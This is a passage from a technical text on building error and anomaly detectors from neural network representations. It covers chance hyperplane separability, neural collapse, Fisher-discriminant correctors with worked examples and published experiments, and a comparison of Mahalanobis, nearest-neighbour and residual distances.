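A cluster of errors helps the detector, because one hyperplane may catch them all, including new ones. An error inside a cluster of normal inputs is harder to separate, since any hyperplane that flags it will probably flag its neighbours too. A cluster may also consist of near-copies, such as successive frames of one video, in which case the sample contains less independent evidence than its size suggests.

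### Whether a perfect split means anything

Once some errors have labels, a builder may find that a hyperplane separates all of them from all the labelled normal inputs. Cover's 1965 theorem gives the probability of such a split when the labels have nothing to do with the representation. As *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states it, the number of ways to label $m$ points in general position in $n$ dimensions so that a hyperplane through the origin separates the two labels is

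$$C(m,n)=2\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{m-1}{k},$$

out of $2^m$ possible labellings. If the hyperplane need not pass through the origin, the sum runs to $k=n$. For the four corners of a square, this gives 14 of the 16 labellings.

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines Cover's proof, which adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that produces an existing labelling can pass through the new point, tilting it slightly either way puts the point on either side, so that labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through the new point uses up one dimension, so $C(m,n-1)$ labellings extend in two ways, and

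$$C(m+1,n)=C(m,n)+C(m,n-1).$$

Dividing the count by $2^m$ gives the share of labellings that are separable. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* (2021) identifies this share as a cumulative binomial probability, the chance of getting at most $n-1$ heads in $m-1$ tosses of a fair coin. With $n$ points there are only $n-1$ tosses, so every labelling is separable. With $2n$ points there are $2n-1$ tosses, and by symmetry exactly half are.

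In high dimensions, the share of labellings that are linearly separable drops abruptly as the number of points passes $2n$. For $n=2048$, it is 99.9% with 3,900 points and 0.1% with 4,300. A perfect split of 3,900 examples in 2,048 dimensions is therefore hardly any evidence that the errors differ from the normal inputs. *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016) gives the general result that, with fewer than $(2-\varepsilon)n$ points, the probability that a random labelling is not separable shrinks exponentially with $n$. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the probability that a random labelling is separable shrinks exponentially above the threshold.

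Here $n$ is usually the full length of the vector, even if the effective dimension is far lower. *Aspects of a phase transition in high-dimensional random geometry* notes that random points from a continuous distribution are in general position with probability one, even if they vary very little in some directions. The earlier vector of 1,000 numbers has an effective dimension of about 10, but a hyperplane can still split 1,001 such vectors in any way by using tiny differences along the 990 minor axes. Points that are not in general position have fewer separable labellings, as *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) explains, but a little noise restores the full count. Longer vectors therefore make meaningless splits easier, even when the added length does not raise the effective dimension.

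Adding computed features has the same effect. Ten coordinates plus their squares and pairwise products make 65 numbers, normally enough to split any 66 points.

If errors are rare, a hyperplane may separate them from normal inputs by chance even when there are many more than $2n$ examples. Cover's theorem counts all labellings equally, and most labellings split the points about evenly. Separating a few points from many is much easier. Suppose a million normal inputs form a 2,048-dimensional Gaussian cloud, and someone picks 20 at random and labels them errors. Along the direction of their average, these 20 lie about ten standard deviations from the centre, while the furthest of the others lie about five. A hyperplane can therefore separate the 20 perfectly, even though there are almost 500 examples per dimension.

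A shuffled-label control deals with both problems. The builder randomly reassigns the labels, keeping the same number of inputs labelled as errors, and repeats the entire fit, including any choice of layer, directions or regularisation. If the shuffled labels also give a perfect split, the original split is not evidence of a real difference.

The builder should then score the fits to the real and shuffled labels on held-out data. The shuffled fits should have an average AUROC of about 0.5, and their spread shows how much the result can vary by chance. With 20 held-out errors and many normal inputs, the standard deviation is about 0.065, so a single AUROC of 0.6 is weak evidence. If the labels were unrelated to the representation, the real fit would beat all of 99 shuffled fits only 1% of the time. Passing this test doesn't show that the detector found the intended difference, because if all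 the errors came from one faulty camera, a detector of that camera would also pass.

### Whether training has removed the needed directions

A held-out test works only for errors the builder has examples of. Detecting other anomalies depends on whether the network's training preserved the features that would distinguish them from normal inputs.

Classifiers can lose such features through neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues first described and *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) summarises. As training continues, the representations of each class shrink towards a single point. The points for the $C$ classes are all the same distance apart and form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes and a regular tetrahedron for four. These points span only $C-1$ dimensions, so a fully collapsed network with ten classes and 2,048 features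 uses nine dimensions, and its representations of normal inputs don't vary in the other 2,039.

A direction along which normal inputs don't vary is ideal for detecting anomalies that do vary along it, because even a small deviation stands out. The direction doesn't help if the network has stopped responding to the distinguishing feature, because then anomalies don't vary along it either.

Yang and colleagues argue that this happens when all the training images come from one domain, such as microscope slides of tissue. Features shared by all the slides don't help to distinguish one tissue from another, so the training objective doesn't reward preserving them. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, tends to remove them. In their simplified linear model, an optimal network can discard everything except the direction that separates the classes. A satellite photograph would then differ from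 a slide mainly in features the network has discarded.

They trained ResNet-50 networks, which have 2,048 features, on eight such datasets. The table shows the share of variance within classes and the effective dimension after standard training, and the effective rank after the remedy described below.

| Training images | Classes | Variance within classes | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Effective rank after remedy |
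|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 6 | 1% | 5.2 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 7% | 5.3 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 6% | 8.1 | 6.6 | 15.9 |
| Clothing | 7 | 3% | 6.2 | 5.7 | 18.0 |
| Food | 67 | 2% | 65.3 | 56.8 | 117.1 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 65% | 4.5 | 2.1 | 47.0 |
| Waste | 6 | 77% | 79.0 | 30.3 | 64.9 |
| Rocks | 5 | 90% | 307.9 | 119.9 | 389.3 |

For six of the eight, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rank for waste and rocks to the variety of images within each class. Incomplete training is another possible explanation for rocks, since the network had only 1,245 training images and reached 67% accuracy.

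Their remedy is teacher-guided training. The teacher is DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels on a wide range of images, and its weights stay fixed. For each training image, they take the teacher's representation and remove the directions that separate the class means. The new network learns to predict what remains while it learns to classify. After training, they discard the teacher and the part of the network that made these predictions, so the classifier takes no longer to run than one trained without a teacher.

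The false positive rates here are for the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies. For images from other domains, the average rate fell from 25.6% to 13.9% with a Mahalanobis-distance detector. It fell from 26.4% to 15.7% with ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the representation outside its main directions. For unseen classes from the same domain, the rate fell from 70.1% with both detectors to 59.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 60.7% with ViM, which is still too high for most purposes. The teacher's own representation had a rate of 1.1% on other domains but 81.2% on unseen classes, so a general-purpose network can be very good at recognising images from the wrong domain and still be poor at recognising a new kind of tissue.

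These results support the claim that training can weaken a detector by removing directions, but effective rank alone doesn't predict how well a detector will work. After standard training, the clothing network had an effective rank of 6.2, and the Mahalanobis detector had a false positive rate of 6.3% on other domains. The food network had a higher rank, 65.3, but a false positive rate of 52.2%. Teacher guidance also lowered the rank for waste. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because teacher guidance changes which features the network learns as well as how many.

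The loss of signal was also incomplete. Yang and colleagues measured how much of each representation lay outside the main class directions. In 38 of 40 tests on the standard networks, this amount was larger for anomalies than for normal inputs.

A builder can run the same two measurements. The first is the effective rank of the training representations divided by the number of classes, where a value near 1 suggests collapse. The second compares how much of each representation lies outside the class directions for normal inputs and for a few images from an unrelated source. If the amounts are the same, and the two groups also overlap within the class directions, no detector that uses this layer can separate them, and the builder needs another layer or a second network. Both measurements are worth repeating after any fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on a single domain,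 its effective rank fell during training while the false positive rate tended to rise.

Classification accuracy does not reveal collapse, because collapsed representations work well for classification. Low dimension can even be a sign of high accuracy. In *Quasi-orthogonality and intrinsic dimensions as measures of learning and generalisation*, Zhou, Gorban and colleagues (2022) measured the Fisher-separability dimension of untrained image networks with 64 features and compared it with each design's accuracy after training. Most designs with a dimension of 1 or 2 were among the more accurate ones, and less accurate designs were more common at 3 and above.

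### Longer vectors from different networks

Kazanskii and Kasianov (2025), in *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence*, provide evidence against choosing a network because it has the longest vector. They used separate networks to decide which predictions to trust from six image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each separate network turned images into vectors, or embeddings. The system accepted a prediction only if the test image's embedding was close enough to those of some ImageNet training images.

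Their measure, the normalised confidence gain, compares the accuracy of the accepted predictions with the accuracy of all predictions, averaged over different acceptance rates. A value of 0 means the filter doesn't help, and 1 means every accepted prediction is correct. The table gives the range across the six classifiers on held-out images from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same classes. ViT-S is a smaller network design than ViT-B. Both divide an image into patches, and the number after the slash is the patch width in pixels.

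| Embedding network | Numbers per image | Training images | Normalised confidence gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 1,000 | ImageNet, with labels | 0.17–0.22 |
| DINO-V1 ViT-S/16 | 384 | ImageNet, without labels | 0.31–0.36 |
| DINO-V1 ViT-B/16 | 768 | ImageNet, without labels | 0.35–0.39 |
| DINO-V1 ViT-B/8 | 768 | ImageNet, without labels | 0.37–0.41 |
| DINO-V2 ViT-S/14 | 384 | 142 million images, without labels | 0.36–0.40 |
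| DINO-V2 ViT-B/14 | 768 | 142 million images, without labels | 0.38–0.45 |

The longest embedding did worst by a wide margin. Kazanskii and Kasianov attribute DINO-V2's advantage mainly to its larger and more varied training set. The training set can't explain why the smallest DINO-V1 network also beat MobileNet-V2, since both learned from the same images. The two networks differ in design and in their use of labels. MobileNet-V2's last feature layer normally has 1,280 numbers, so its 1,000-number embedding was probably the logits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Reducing the features to logits would have discarded much of the representation.

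Among the DINO-V1 networks, lengthening the embedding from 384 to 768 numbers raised the gain by 0.02 to 0.04, but the larger network also has more parameters. Halving the patch width raised the gain by 0.01 to 0.03 without lengthening the embedding. Kazanskii and Kasianov did not measure any embedding's effective dimension, so we can't tell from their results whether effective dimension would have predicted the ranking better than length did.

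## Building a detector from labelled errors

With some labelled errors, a builder can fit a corrector using a few averages, a covariance matrix and a matrix inversion, without changing the network. The separation theorems are a reason to give each cluster of errors its own hyperplane. Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The procedure below mostly follows theirs, but it sets the thresholds on held-out data and sends each input to only one discriminant, as Gorban and colleagues did in 2021.

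### The procedure

1. Collect one vector per input. It can combine the input, the network's internal signals and its outputs. The layer just before the output is a sensible start, because it holds information that the logits discard. More layers may add evidence, but every extra number also has to be estimated from the same few errors. If adding a layer improves the results on the fitted errors but not on held-out ones, it isn't worth keeping.

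2. Label the errors. People can inspect the network's answers, a stronger system can check them, or later events may reveal the mistakes. Inspection is slow. A stronger system can label thousands of inputs, but the corrector will learn its mistakes too, so a person should check a sample. The errors should come from inputs that the network did not train on, since it may have memorised its training data. The builder then divides the labelled inputs into three parts, for fitting, setting thresholds and final testing.

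3. Subtract the mean of the normal inputs. Some versions subtract the mean of all labelled inputs, which is almost the same when errors are rare. If a fifth of the labelled inputs are errors, however, it moves the origin a fifth of the way towards them and distorts the angles that the clustering step relies on. In that case, the normal inputs will no longer average to zero.

4. Drop the weak principal components. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with more than the average variance. The broken-stick rule usually keeps fewer, because it compares each component's share of the variance with the pieces of a randomly broken stick. A builder can also limit the ratio between the largest and smallest variances, for example to 10. With too few components, the corrector can't separate even the errors it was fitted on. With too many, it separates those but misses new ones.

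5. Whiten the data by dividing each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation among normal inputs. Without this step, the directions with the most variance dominate, and the corrector flags many normal inputs. Tyukin and colleagues optionally rescale every vector to length 1 afterwards. This removes heavy tails, but also any information in the lengths. As a check, held-out normal inputs should have a variance of about 1 in every direction.

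6. Cluster the errors. The usual method is k-means, which assigns each error to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. If $k$ is too small, unrelated errors share a cluster and their average lies close to the normal mean. If it is too large, each cluster has too few errors to average out their individual peculiarities. The inner products between errors in a cluster should be clearly positive on average.

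7. Compute a Fisher discriminant for each cluster. If $\mu_0$ and $S_0$ are the mean and covariance of the normal inputs, and $\mu_j$ and $S_j$ those of cluster $j$, its direction is
$$w_j=(S_0+S_j)^{-1}(\mu_j-\mu_0).$$
After whitening, $S_0$ is the identity matrix and $\mu_0$ is zero. For a cluster of only a few errors, $S_j$ is mostly noise, and leaving it out gives the simpler rule $w_j=\mu_j$. A support vector machine can often separate the fitted errors with fewer false alarms, but it may follow those particular errors too closely.

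8. Set each threshold on held-out normal inputs. For a false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of them exceed. Tyukin and colleagues instead use the lowest score of any error in the cluster, so that the corrector flags every known error. One mislabelled error can then pull the threshold down among the normal inputs. They guard against this by discarding any discriminant whose threshold is too low. The held-out method needs plenty of data, because only about ten of 1,000 normal inputs lie above a 1% threshold, and the true rate could easily be 0.7% or 1.3%.

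9. Send each new input to the discriminant of the nearest cluster centre, after the same centring, projection and whitening. The 2018 algorithm runs every discriminant and flags the input if any of them does. That can catch an error that lies nearest to the wrong centre, but the false alarms of the separate discriminants add up. With one discriminant per input, the overall rate stays at 1% if the builder sets each threshold on the normal inputs sent to that cluster. If many held-out errors pass their own discriminant but would have failed another, the clusters are a poor guide to where inputs should go.

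Once the corrector flags an input, the system can withhold the answer, raise an alarm or substitute a different label. Substitution is safe only if nearly all the errors in a cluster have the same correct label. If the network called a cluster of blurred cats "fox", the system could substitute "cat", but no single label would correct a cluster of many kinds of blurred animals.

### A worked example

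Suppose there are three normal inputs and one error, each with three coordinates. The normal inputs average $(10,5,7)$. Their third coordinate is always 7, so its variance is zero and step 4 drops it. The table shows the points before and after centring, with two possible scores.

| Input | Vector | After steps 3 and 4 | Score without whitening | Fisher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $(4,4,7)$ | $(-6,-1)$ | $-26$ | $-12$ |
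| Normal | $(16,4,7)$ | $(6,-1)$ | 22 | 0 |
| Normal | $(10,7,7)$ | $(0,2)$ | 4 | 12 |
| Error | $(14,7,8)$ | $(4,2)$ | 20 | 16 |

Without whitening, the direction is the error itself, $(4,2)$. One normal input then scores 22 and the error scores 20, so no threshold on this score can separate the error from all three normal inputs.

To compute the Fisher score, we need the variances of the normal inputs, which are $(36+36+0)/3=24$ and $(1+1+4)/3=2$. The covariance between the two coordinates is $(6-6+0)/3=0$, so we can divide each of the error's coordinates by its variance, which gives $(4/24,\,2/2)=(1/6,\,1)$. Multiplying by 6 to avoid fractions gives $w=(1,6)$. The error now scores $4+12=16$ and the highest-scoring normal input scores 12, so a threshold of 14 separates them.

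This perfect split is little evidence of how well the detector would work on new inputs. If new normal inputs were Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, their scores would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{24+36\times2}\approx9.8$, and a threshold of 14 would flag about 8% of them. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% requires a threshold of about 22.8, which would miss the known error because it is only 1.6 standard deviations from the normal mean. In 100 whitened dimensions, an error of typical length would be about ten standard deviations from the mean.

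The dropped coordinate could also have separated the error, which has an 8 where every normal input has a 7. Three inputs are far too few to show that normal inputs never vary in that coordinate, but with thousands, the dropped directions would be worth checking separately.

A second error at $(6,3,7)$ shows why the clustering step matters. After centring it is $(-4,-2)$, exactly opposite the first error. The two average to zero, so a single cluster would give no direction. With two clusters, each error gets its own discriminant.

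### Adding errors later

When users report a new error, the builder can add it to the nearest cluster and recompute that cluster's discriminant, or start a new cluster if the error has little in common with the existing ones. Gorban and colleagues designed their 2021 system to do this automatically. Since the original network doesn't change, removing a corrector restores the network's previous behaviour.

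In their 2020 review, Gorban and colleagues warn that correctors could conflict if a system makes too many mistakes. In their 2021 paper, they add that each correction may make later ones less likely to succeed, and compare this to technical debt, the extra work that quick software fixes create over time. They propose eventually retraining the network, using the corrected system to label the training data. A practical time to retrain is when the correctors together produce more false alarms than users will accept.

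### The pedestrian detector of 2016

Gorban and colleagues first tested correctors on VGG-11, an image network they had trained to recognise pedestrians. The errors were false alarms, and the normal inputs were correct detections. For each detection they took 4,096 numbers from the second-to-last fully connected layer. The broken-stick rule gave 13 as the number of principal components to keep and the Kaiser rule gave 45, but they tried 50 and 2,000.

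Without whitening, correctors each built from one false alarm rejected an average of 2.1% of the 114,000 correct detections, or about 2,400. With whitening, the Fisher discriminant separated each of 25 false alarms, tested one at a time, from all 114,000 correct detections, for both numbers of components. Whitening clearly helped, but the correct detections came from the same training data as the covariance matrix, so this tested the separation of known points.

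Removing 25 randomly chosen false alarms with one hyperplane was harder. Separation was never perfect with 50 components, but it always was with more than 87. The paper's explanation is that the group's hyperplane lies closer to the centre.

They then used a street video from Nottingham with 2,896 correct detections and 189 false alarms, keeping 2,000 components. A Fisher corrector could remove single false alarms without losing correct detections, but it lost more correct detections as they built it from more false alarms. Gorban and Tyukin later linked these growing losses to the random choice of false alarms.

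A support vector machine removed 13 false alarms from this video without losing any correct detections, and its losses grew more slowly. The Fisher corrector removed considerably more false alarms than were used to build it. This is the study's best evidence that a corrector can catch new errors, although false alarms from neighbouring frames may be almost identical.

On two other image sequences, the support vector machine removed every false alarm:

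| Sequence | False alarms before | False alarms after | Correct detections before | Correct detections after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 31 | 0 | 490 | 489 |
| ETH Linthescher | 9 | 0 | 4,288 | 4,170 |

In the second result, removing nine false alarms also removed 118 correct detections, which is too many for most purposes. The zeros are also weak evidence about new errors, because Gorban and colleagues trained a separate corrector for each sequence on false alarms from that same sequence.

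### The correcting ensembles of 2018

Tyukin and colleagues tested new errors more directly. They trained an Inception network, another image classifier, to recognise the ten digits in American Sign Language from 1,000 photographs of each. It classified 82.4% of 10,000 further photographs correctly. It made 1,760 errors, and the number per digit ranged from 10 for the digit 0 to 410 for the digit 4.

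They built the correctors on 80% of these photographs, including 1,408 errors, and tested them on the remaining 20%, which included 352 errors. The Kaiser rule reduced the representation to 174 components. They then grouped the training errors into 76, 150, 224 or 298 clusters and built a discriminant for each cluster. A second version of the algorithm added another hyperplane to each discriminant to accept normal inputs that the first hyperplane had flagged by mistake.

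On the training photographs, performance improved with the number of clusters, and the paired version lost almost no correct answers. On the test photographs, performance levelled off as the number of clusters grew, and the simpler version caught up with the paired one. Tyukin and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. With 298 clusters, each discriminant was fitted to fewer than five errors on average.

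They also found that, apart from a few modest groups, the errors were nearly at right angles to one another after whitening. This probably limited the results more than the choice of algorithm did.

The same group, Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, had more success with a face detector in *Bringing the Blessing of Dimensionality to the Edge*. They ran an older, simple detector on street video from Montreal and used a stronger one to label its results, which gave 21,896 correct detections and 9,372 false alarms. They represented each detected region by its 12,288 raw pixel values, reduced to 200 components. They then built one Fisher discriminant from half the data, without clustering the errors. On the other half, it removed about 90% of false alarms and lost about 5% of correct detections. The share of detections that were really faces would therefore rise from 70% to about 96%.

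The result was probably better partly because about 4,700 training errors were enough to estimate the mean of the errors accurately in only 200 components. The simple detector may also have repeated the same mistakes. But all the images came from one body of footage, so if neighbouring frames fell into different halves, some test errors were nearly copies of training errors.

### The CIFAR-10 study of 2021

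For their 2021 study, Gorban and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 0.84 on the training images and 0.73 on the test images. They represented each image by 393 numbers, the nine output probabilities and three groups of 128 internal signals, and reduced these to 20 principal components.

One of their two tasks was to predict the network's errors. They fitted the corrector on training images and tested it on test images, with either one cluster or ten. The corrector did better with ten clusters, catching about 70% of errors and passing about 70% of the images the network labelled correctly. Clustering made less difference when they left out two of the groups of internal signals.

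The system answered incorrectly on about 2,430 of the 9,000 test images. At 70%, the corrector would flag about 1,700 of these errors, along with 1,970 correct answers, so more than half its warnings would be false alarms. Accuracy would be about 86% on the images it passed, compared with 73% on all images, but the system would have to withhold an answer for 41% of them. If the scores for errors and correct answers were Gaussian with equal spread, this performance would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77.

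Although the paper describes a system that clusters errors, the experiment clustered the correctly classified images. It centred and whitened the data using the errors, divided the correct images into clusters, and built a discriminant between the errors and each cluster. This can work well when correct images form distinct groups, such as one for each class. The experiment does not test whether errors with a common cause share a cluster.

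The choice of errors may also have lowered the result. The corrector learned from images that the network still got wrong after training on them, and these are probably harder than the new images it typically gets wrong. The sign-language study avoided this problem by taking its errors from photographs that the network had not trained on.

Gorban and colleagues tried more cluster counts for their other task, in which a corrector using the same algorithm had to recognise the missing tenth class, trucks. With 20 components, the gains levelled off at about ten clusters. With 100 components, one cluster did almost as well as several, and 300 clusters overfitted, although the test results remained similar to those for ten clusters. With 300 clusters and 300 components, performance collapsed because each cluster had fewer than 170 images from which to estimate its covariance in 300 dimensions.

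The correctors in this study also worked with far more images than the theorems cover. Gorban and colleagues calculate that in 20 dimensions a random point is reliably separable from only 121 others, but the study used tens of thousands of images. They suggest that the correctors still worked because the images form clusters, so the number of clusters matters more than the number of images.

### The missing comparisons

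These experiments don't establish whether a corrector is better than a confidence threshold tuned on the same data. The sign-language study comes closest to an answer. Tyukin and colleagues varied the confidence the network needed to give an answer, and plotted its performance with and without the correctors. They report that the correctors removed a significant share of errors when the required confidence was low, and suggest that this is because the training errors were collected with no confidence requirement. They give no summary figure for how many more errors the correctors catch than a threshold does for the same number of correct answers lost.

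The comparison matters most for the CIFAR-10 study, where the output probabilities were among the 393 numbers. A corrector should be able to do at least as well as any score computed from its inputs, but the principal components may not have preserved the network's confidence. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while internal signals can vary much more, so 20 components chosen by variance may mostly reflect the internal signals.

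None of the studies tested a finished corrector on data from a new source. A new source can shift the normal inputs along a discriminant's direction and make its threshold wrong. If the normal inputs' average score rises by half a standard deviation, a false positive rate of 1% becomes about 3.4%, even if the corrector still ranks errors above normal inputs almost as well as before.

More recent research on vision networks fills some of these gaps for other error predictors. Kalita and Singh compared their consistency score with the network's confidence, and Kazanskii and Kasianov tested their distance-based filter on a newer collection of photographs. Their results do not show how a Fisher corrector would compare with a confidence threshold.

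Comparing the corrector with a confidence threshold takes little extra work. The builder sets both to the same false positive rate on the same held-out normal inputs, then counts how many held-out errors each one catches. If the corrector catches no more than the threshold, the confidence score is enough for errors of that kind.

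## Detecting anomalies without labelled examples

Without labelled anomalies, the builder of a detector doesn't know which direction separates anomalies from normal data, and this removes much of the benefit of extra dimensions. Builders usually measure how far an input lies from the normal data instead. This distance adds up the deviations in every direction, so each direction in which the anomaly is ordinary adds noise.

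### What an unknown direction costs

Suppose normal inputs, after whitening, form a Gaussian cloud in $n=1000$ dimensions. The squared distance of a normal input from the mean is the sum of 1,000 squared standard Gaussian variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45.

Suppose that anomalies form a cloud of the same shape with its centre $D=3$ units away. By Pythagoras, this raises the average squared distance by only 9, to 1,009, so distance has an AUROC of only 0.56. A builder who knows the direction of the shift can project every input onto it. The projected means are 3 apart, with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an AUROC of 0.98. At a false positive rate of 1%, the projection catches 75% of the anomalies, compared with 1.7% for distance.

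For other values of $D$ and $n$, the squared distance of an anomaly has mean $n+D^2$ and variance $2n+4D^2$, so in high dimensions

$$\text{AUROC (distance)}\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2\sqrt{n+D^2}}\right),\qquad \text{AUROC (known direction)}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

To keep the first expression constant as $n$ grows, $D^2$ has to grow like $\sqrt n$, so $D$ has to grow like $n^{1/4}$. With a known direction, a constant $D$ is enough. In every row of the table, a known direction gives an AUROC of 0.98 at a displacement of 3 and 0.9 at a displacement of 1.8.

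| Dimensions | AUROC of distance, displacement 3 | Displacement for an AUROC of 0.9, using distance | AUROC of distance, shift of 0.2 in every coordinate | AUROC with known direction, same shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 3.3 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 5.4 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 9.2 | 0.73 | over 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 16.1 | 0.98 | over 0.999 |

Distance does improve with dimension in the last two columns, where every coordinate shifts by 0.2, because $D^2=0.04n$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$. But it needs 10,000 coordinates to reach an AUROC that a known direction reaches with about 190.

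If an anomaly is equally likely to lie in any direction, no other score can avoid this loss. The density of anomalies then depends only on distance from the centre, and the likelihood ratio rises with that distance, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma distance is the best possible score. A builder can do better only by assuming something about the anomalies. For example, if the displacement is known to be confined to ten particular directions, measuring distance in those ten alone gives an AUROC of 0.86 for a displacement of 3, however many dimensions the full vector has.

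### Distance concentration and irrelevant dimensions

The points of a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian cloud, as we saw, are all roughly the same distance apart, an effect that Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) call distance concentration. The standard theorem comes from a 1999 paper by Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* Let $d$ be the distance from a test point to a random data point. If

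$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d^2)}{(\mathbb E\,d^2)^2}\to0$$

as the dimension grows, then for any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that the furthest data point is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest tends to 1. The proof divides each squared distance by its mean. The variance of this ratio tends to zero, so the ratio itself tends to 1. With a fixed number of data points, the smallest and largest ratios also tend to 1.

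Beyer and colleagues show that the condition can hold without independent coordinates, as in a distribution where every coordinate is correlated with every other. It also holds for independent Gaussian coordinates whose variances shrink as $1, 1/2, 1/3$ and so on. It fails when all the coordinates are copies of one number, because the points then lie on a line. In their simulations, the contrast between near and far points could blur with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

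For Gaussian data, the quantity in the condition is exactly 2 divided by the participation ratio, one of the earlier measures of effective dimension. Distances therefore concentrate only if the effective dimension grows without limit. With the shrinking variances, 1,000 coordinates have a participation ratio of only 34. If every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.1, the ratio can never exceed 100, and some contrast remains however long the vector is. Durrant and Kabán, in *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful*, prove the converse of the 1999 theorem, so contrast survives when the relative variance does not vanish. They apply this result to data generated from hidden factors shared by many coordinates.

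Beyer and colleagues also point out that nearest neighbours can still be useful in high dimensions. If the data form well-separated clusters and the test point belongs to one of them, the points in that cluster remain clearly closer to it than the rest. A classifier's representations often form such clusters.

In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) object that people use "curse of dimensionality" for several separate problems, including distance concentration and irrelevant attributes that conceal relevant ones. In their tutorial of the same year, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, they argue that concentration is not the main problem for detecting outliers. They placed one outlier two standard deviations from the mean in every coordinate of a Gaussian sample of 100,000 points. It stood out more clearly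 as they added dimensions.

In the table's example of a 0.2 shift in 10,000 dimensions, normal inputs lie about 100 units from the centre and anomalies about 102. The difference is only 2%, but each group's distances have a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the two groups hardly overlap. Concentration shrinks the spread relative to the average distance, which can make a small relative difference easier to detect.

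Zimek and colleagues then kept the number of dimensions at 100 and varied how many were relevant. The outlier was two standard deviations out in the relevant dimensions and random in the rest, and it stood out only when enough dimensions were relevant. Calculating distances from the centre shows how much the irrelevant dimensions can hide it. If ten dimensions are relevant, the outlier's squared distance in those ten is 40, and only about two of 100,000 normal points lie further out. In all 100 dimensions, its squared distance is typically 130, and about 2,400 of the normal points lie further out.

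Zimek and colleagues are right that irrelevant dimensions cause the harm, and the $n^{1/4}$ rule gives its size. But someone building a detector can't just delete those dimensions because, as they also point out, different attributes can be relevant to different outliers. A direction that adds only noise for one kind of anomaly may provide the only evidence of another.

Concentration makes it hard to choose a threshold in advance. In 1,000 whitened dimensions, a threshold of 30 on distance from the centre flags about 99% of normal inputs, and a threshold of 34 flags about 0.04%. Zimek and colleagues also note that outlier scores can rank points well even when their absolute values mean little. Both are reasons to set thresholds on held-out normal inputs.

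### Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and residual distances

Most detectors built without labelled anomalies use one of three distances. For a classifier with class means $\mu_c$ and a shared within-class covariance $\Sigma$, the Mahalanobis score of a representation $h$ is

$$M(h)=\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)=\min_c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\big(u_i\cdot(h-\mu_c)\big)^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $u_i$ are the principal axes of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_i$ the variances along them. A displacement of $s$ along axis $i$ adds $s^2/\lambda_i$ on average, so even a small movement along a narrow axis can count heavily. With a single class, this is the squared distance from the mean after whitening.

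The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts a second distance, which uses the mean and covariance of all normal inputs regardless of class. The two distances are equal along whitened directions in which the classes have the same mean, so these directions cancel. With k classes, at most k − 1 directions remain. The subtraction removes noise from the other directions, but also any evidence of an anomaly in them.

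The nearest-neighbour score is the distance $r_k(h)$ from $h$ to its $k$th nearest normal example. It assumes nothing about the shape of the normal data, so it can detect an anomaly in an empty region between two clusters, even if the overall mean also lies there. But normal inputs in sparse regions get high scores too. Suppose neighbours are 0.1 apart in one cluster and 1 apart in another. An anomaly 0.5 from the first cluster gets a lower score than ordinary members of the second. The local outlier factor, which Zimek and colleagues also describe, corrects for this by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. This factor would be about 5 for the anomaly and about 1 for normal inputs in either cluster.

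The residual score measures what remains of an input after projection onto the main principal axes. If the columns of $U$ are the $k$ axes with the most variance and $\mu$ is the overall mean, it is

$$R(h)=\lVert(I-UU^{\top})(h-\mu)\rVert.$$

The earlier vector, with variance 1 along ten axes and 0.0001 along the other 990, shows how these scores differ. One kind of anomaly shifts it by 5 along a high-variance axis, or five standard deviations, and the other shifts it by 0.12 along a low-variance axis, or twelve standard deviations. The table gives AUROCs for Gaussian data with known means and covariances.

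| Score | Moves 5 along a wide axis | Moves 0.12 along a narrow axis |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all 1,000 axes | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, ten wide axes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Residual outside the ten wide axes | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Nearest-neighbour distance in the original coordinates gives results much like those in the second row. The wide axes dominate it, so a displacement of 0.12 at right angles to them hardly changes distances of one or two units. After whitening, all 1,000 axes would count equally, and noise from the 990 narrow axes would hide most of the first displacement.

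### Anomalies on and off the manifold

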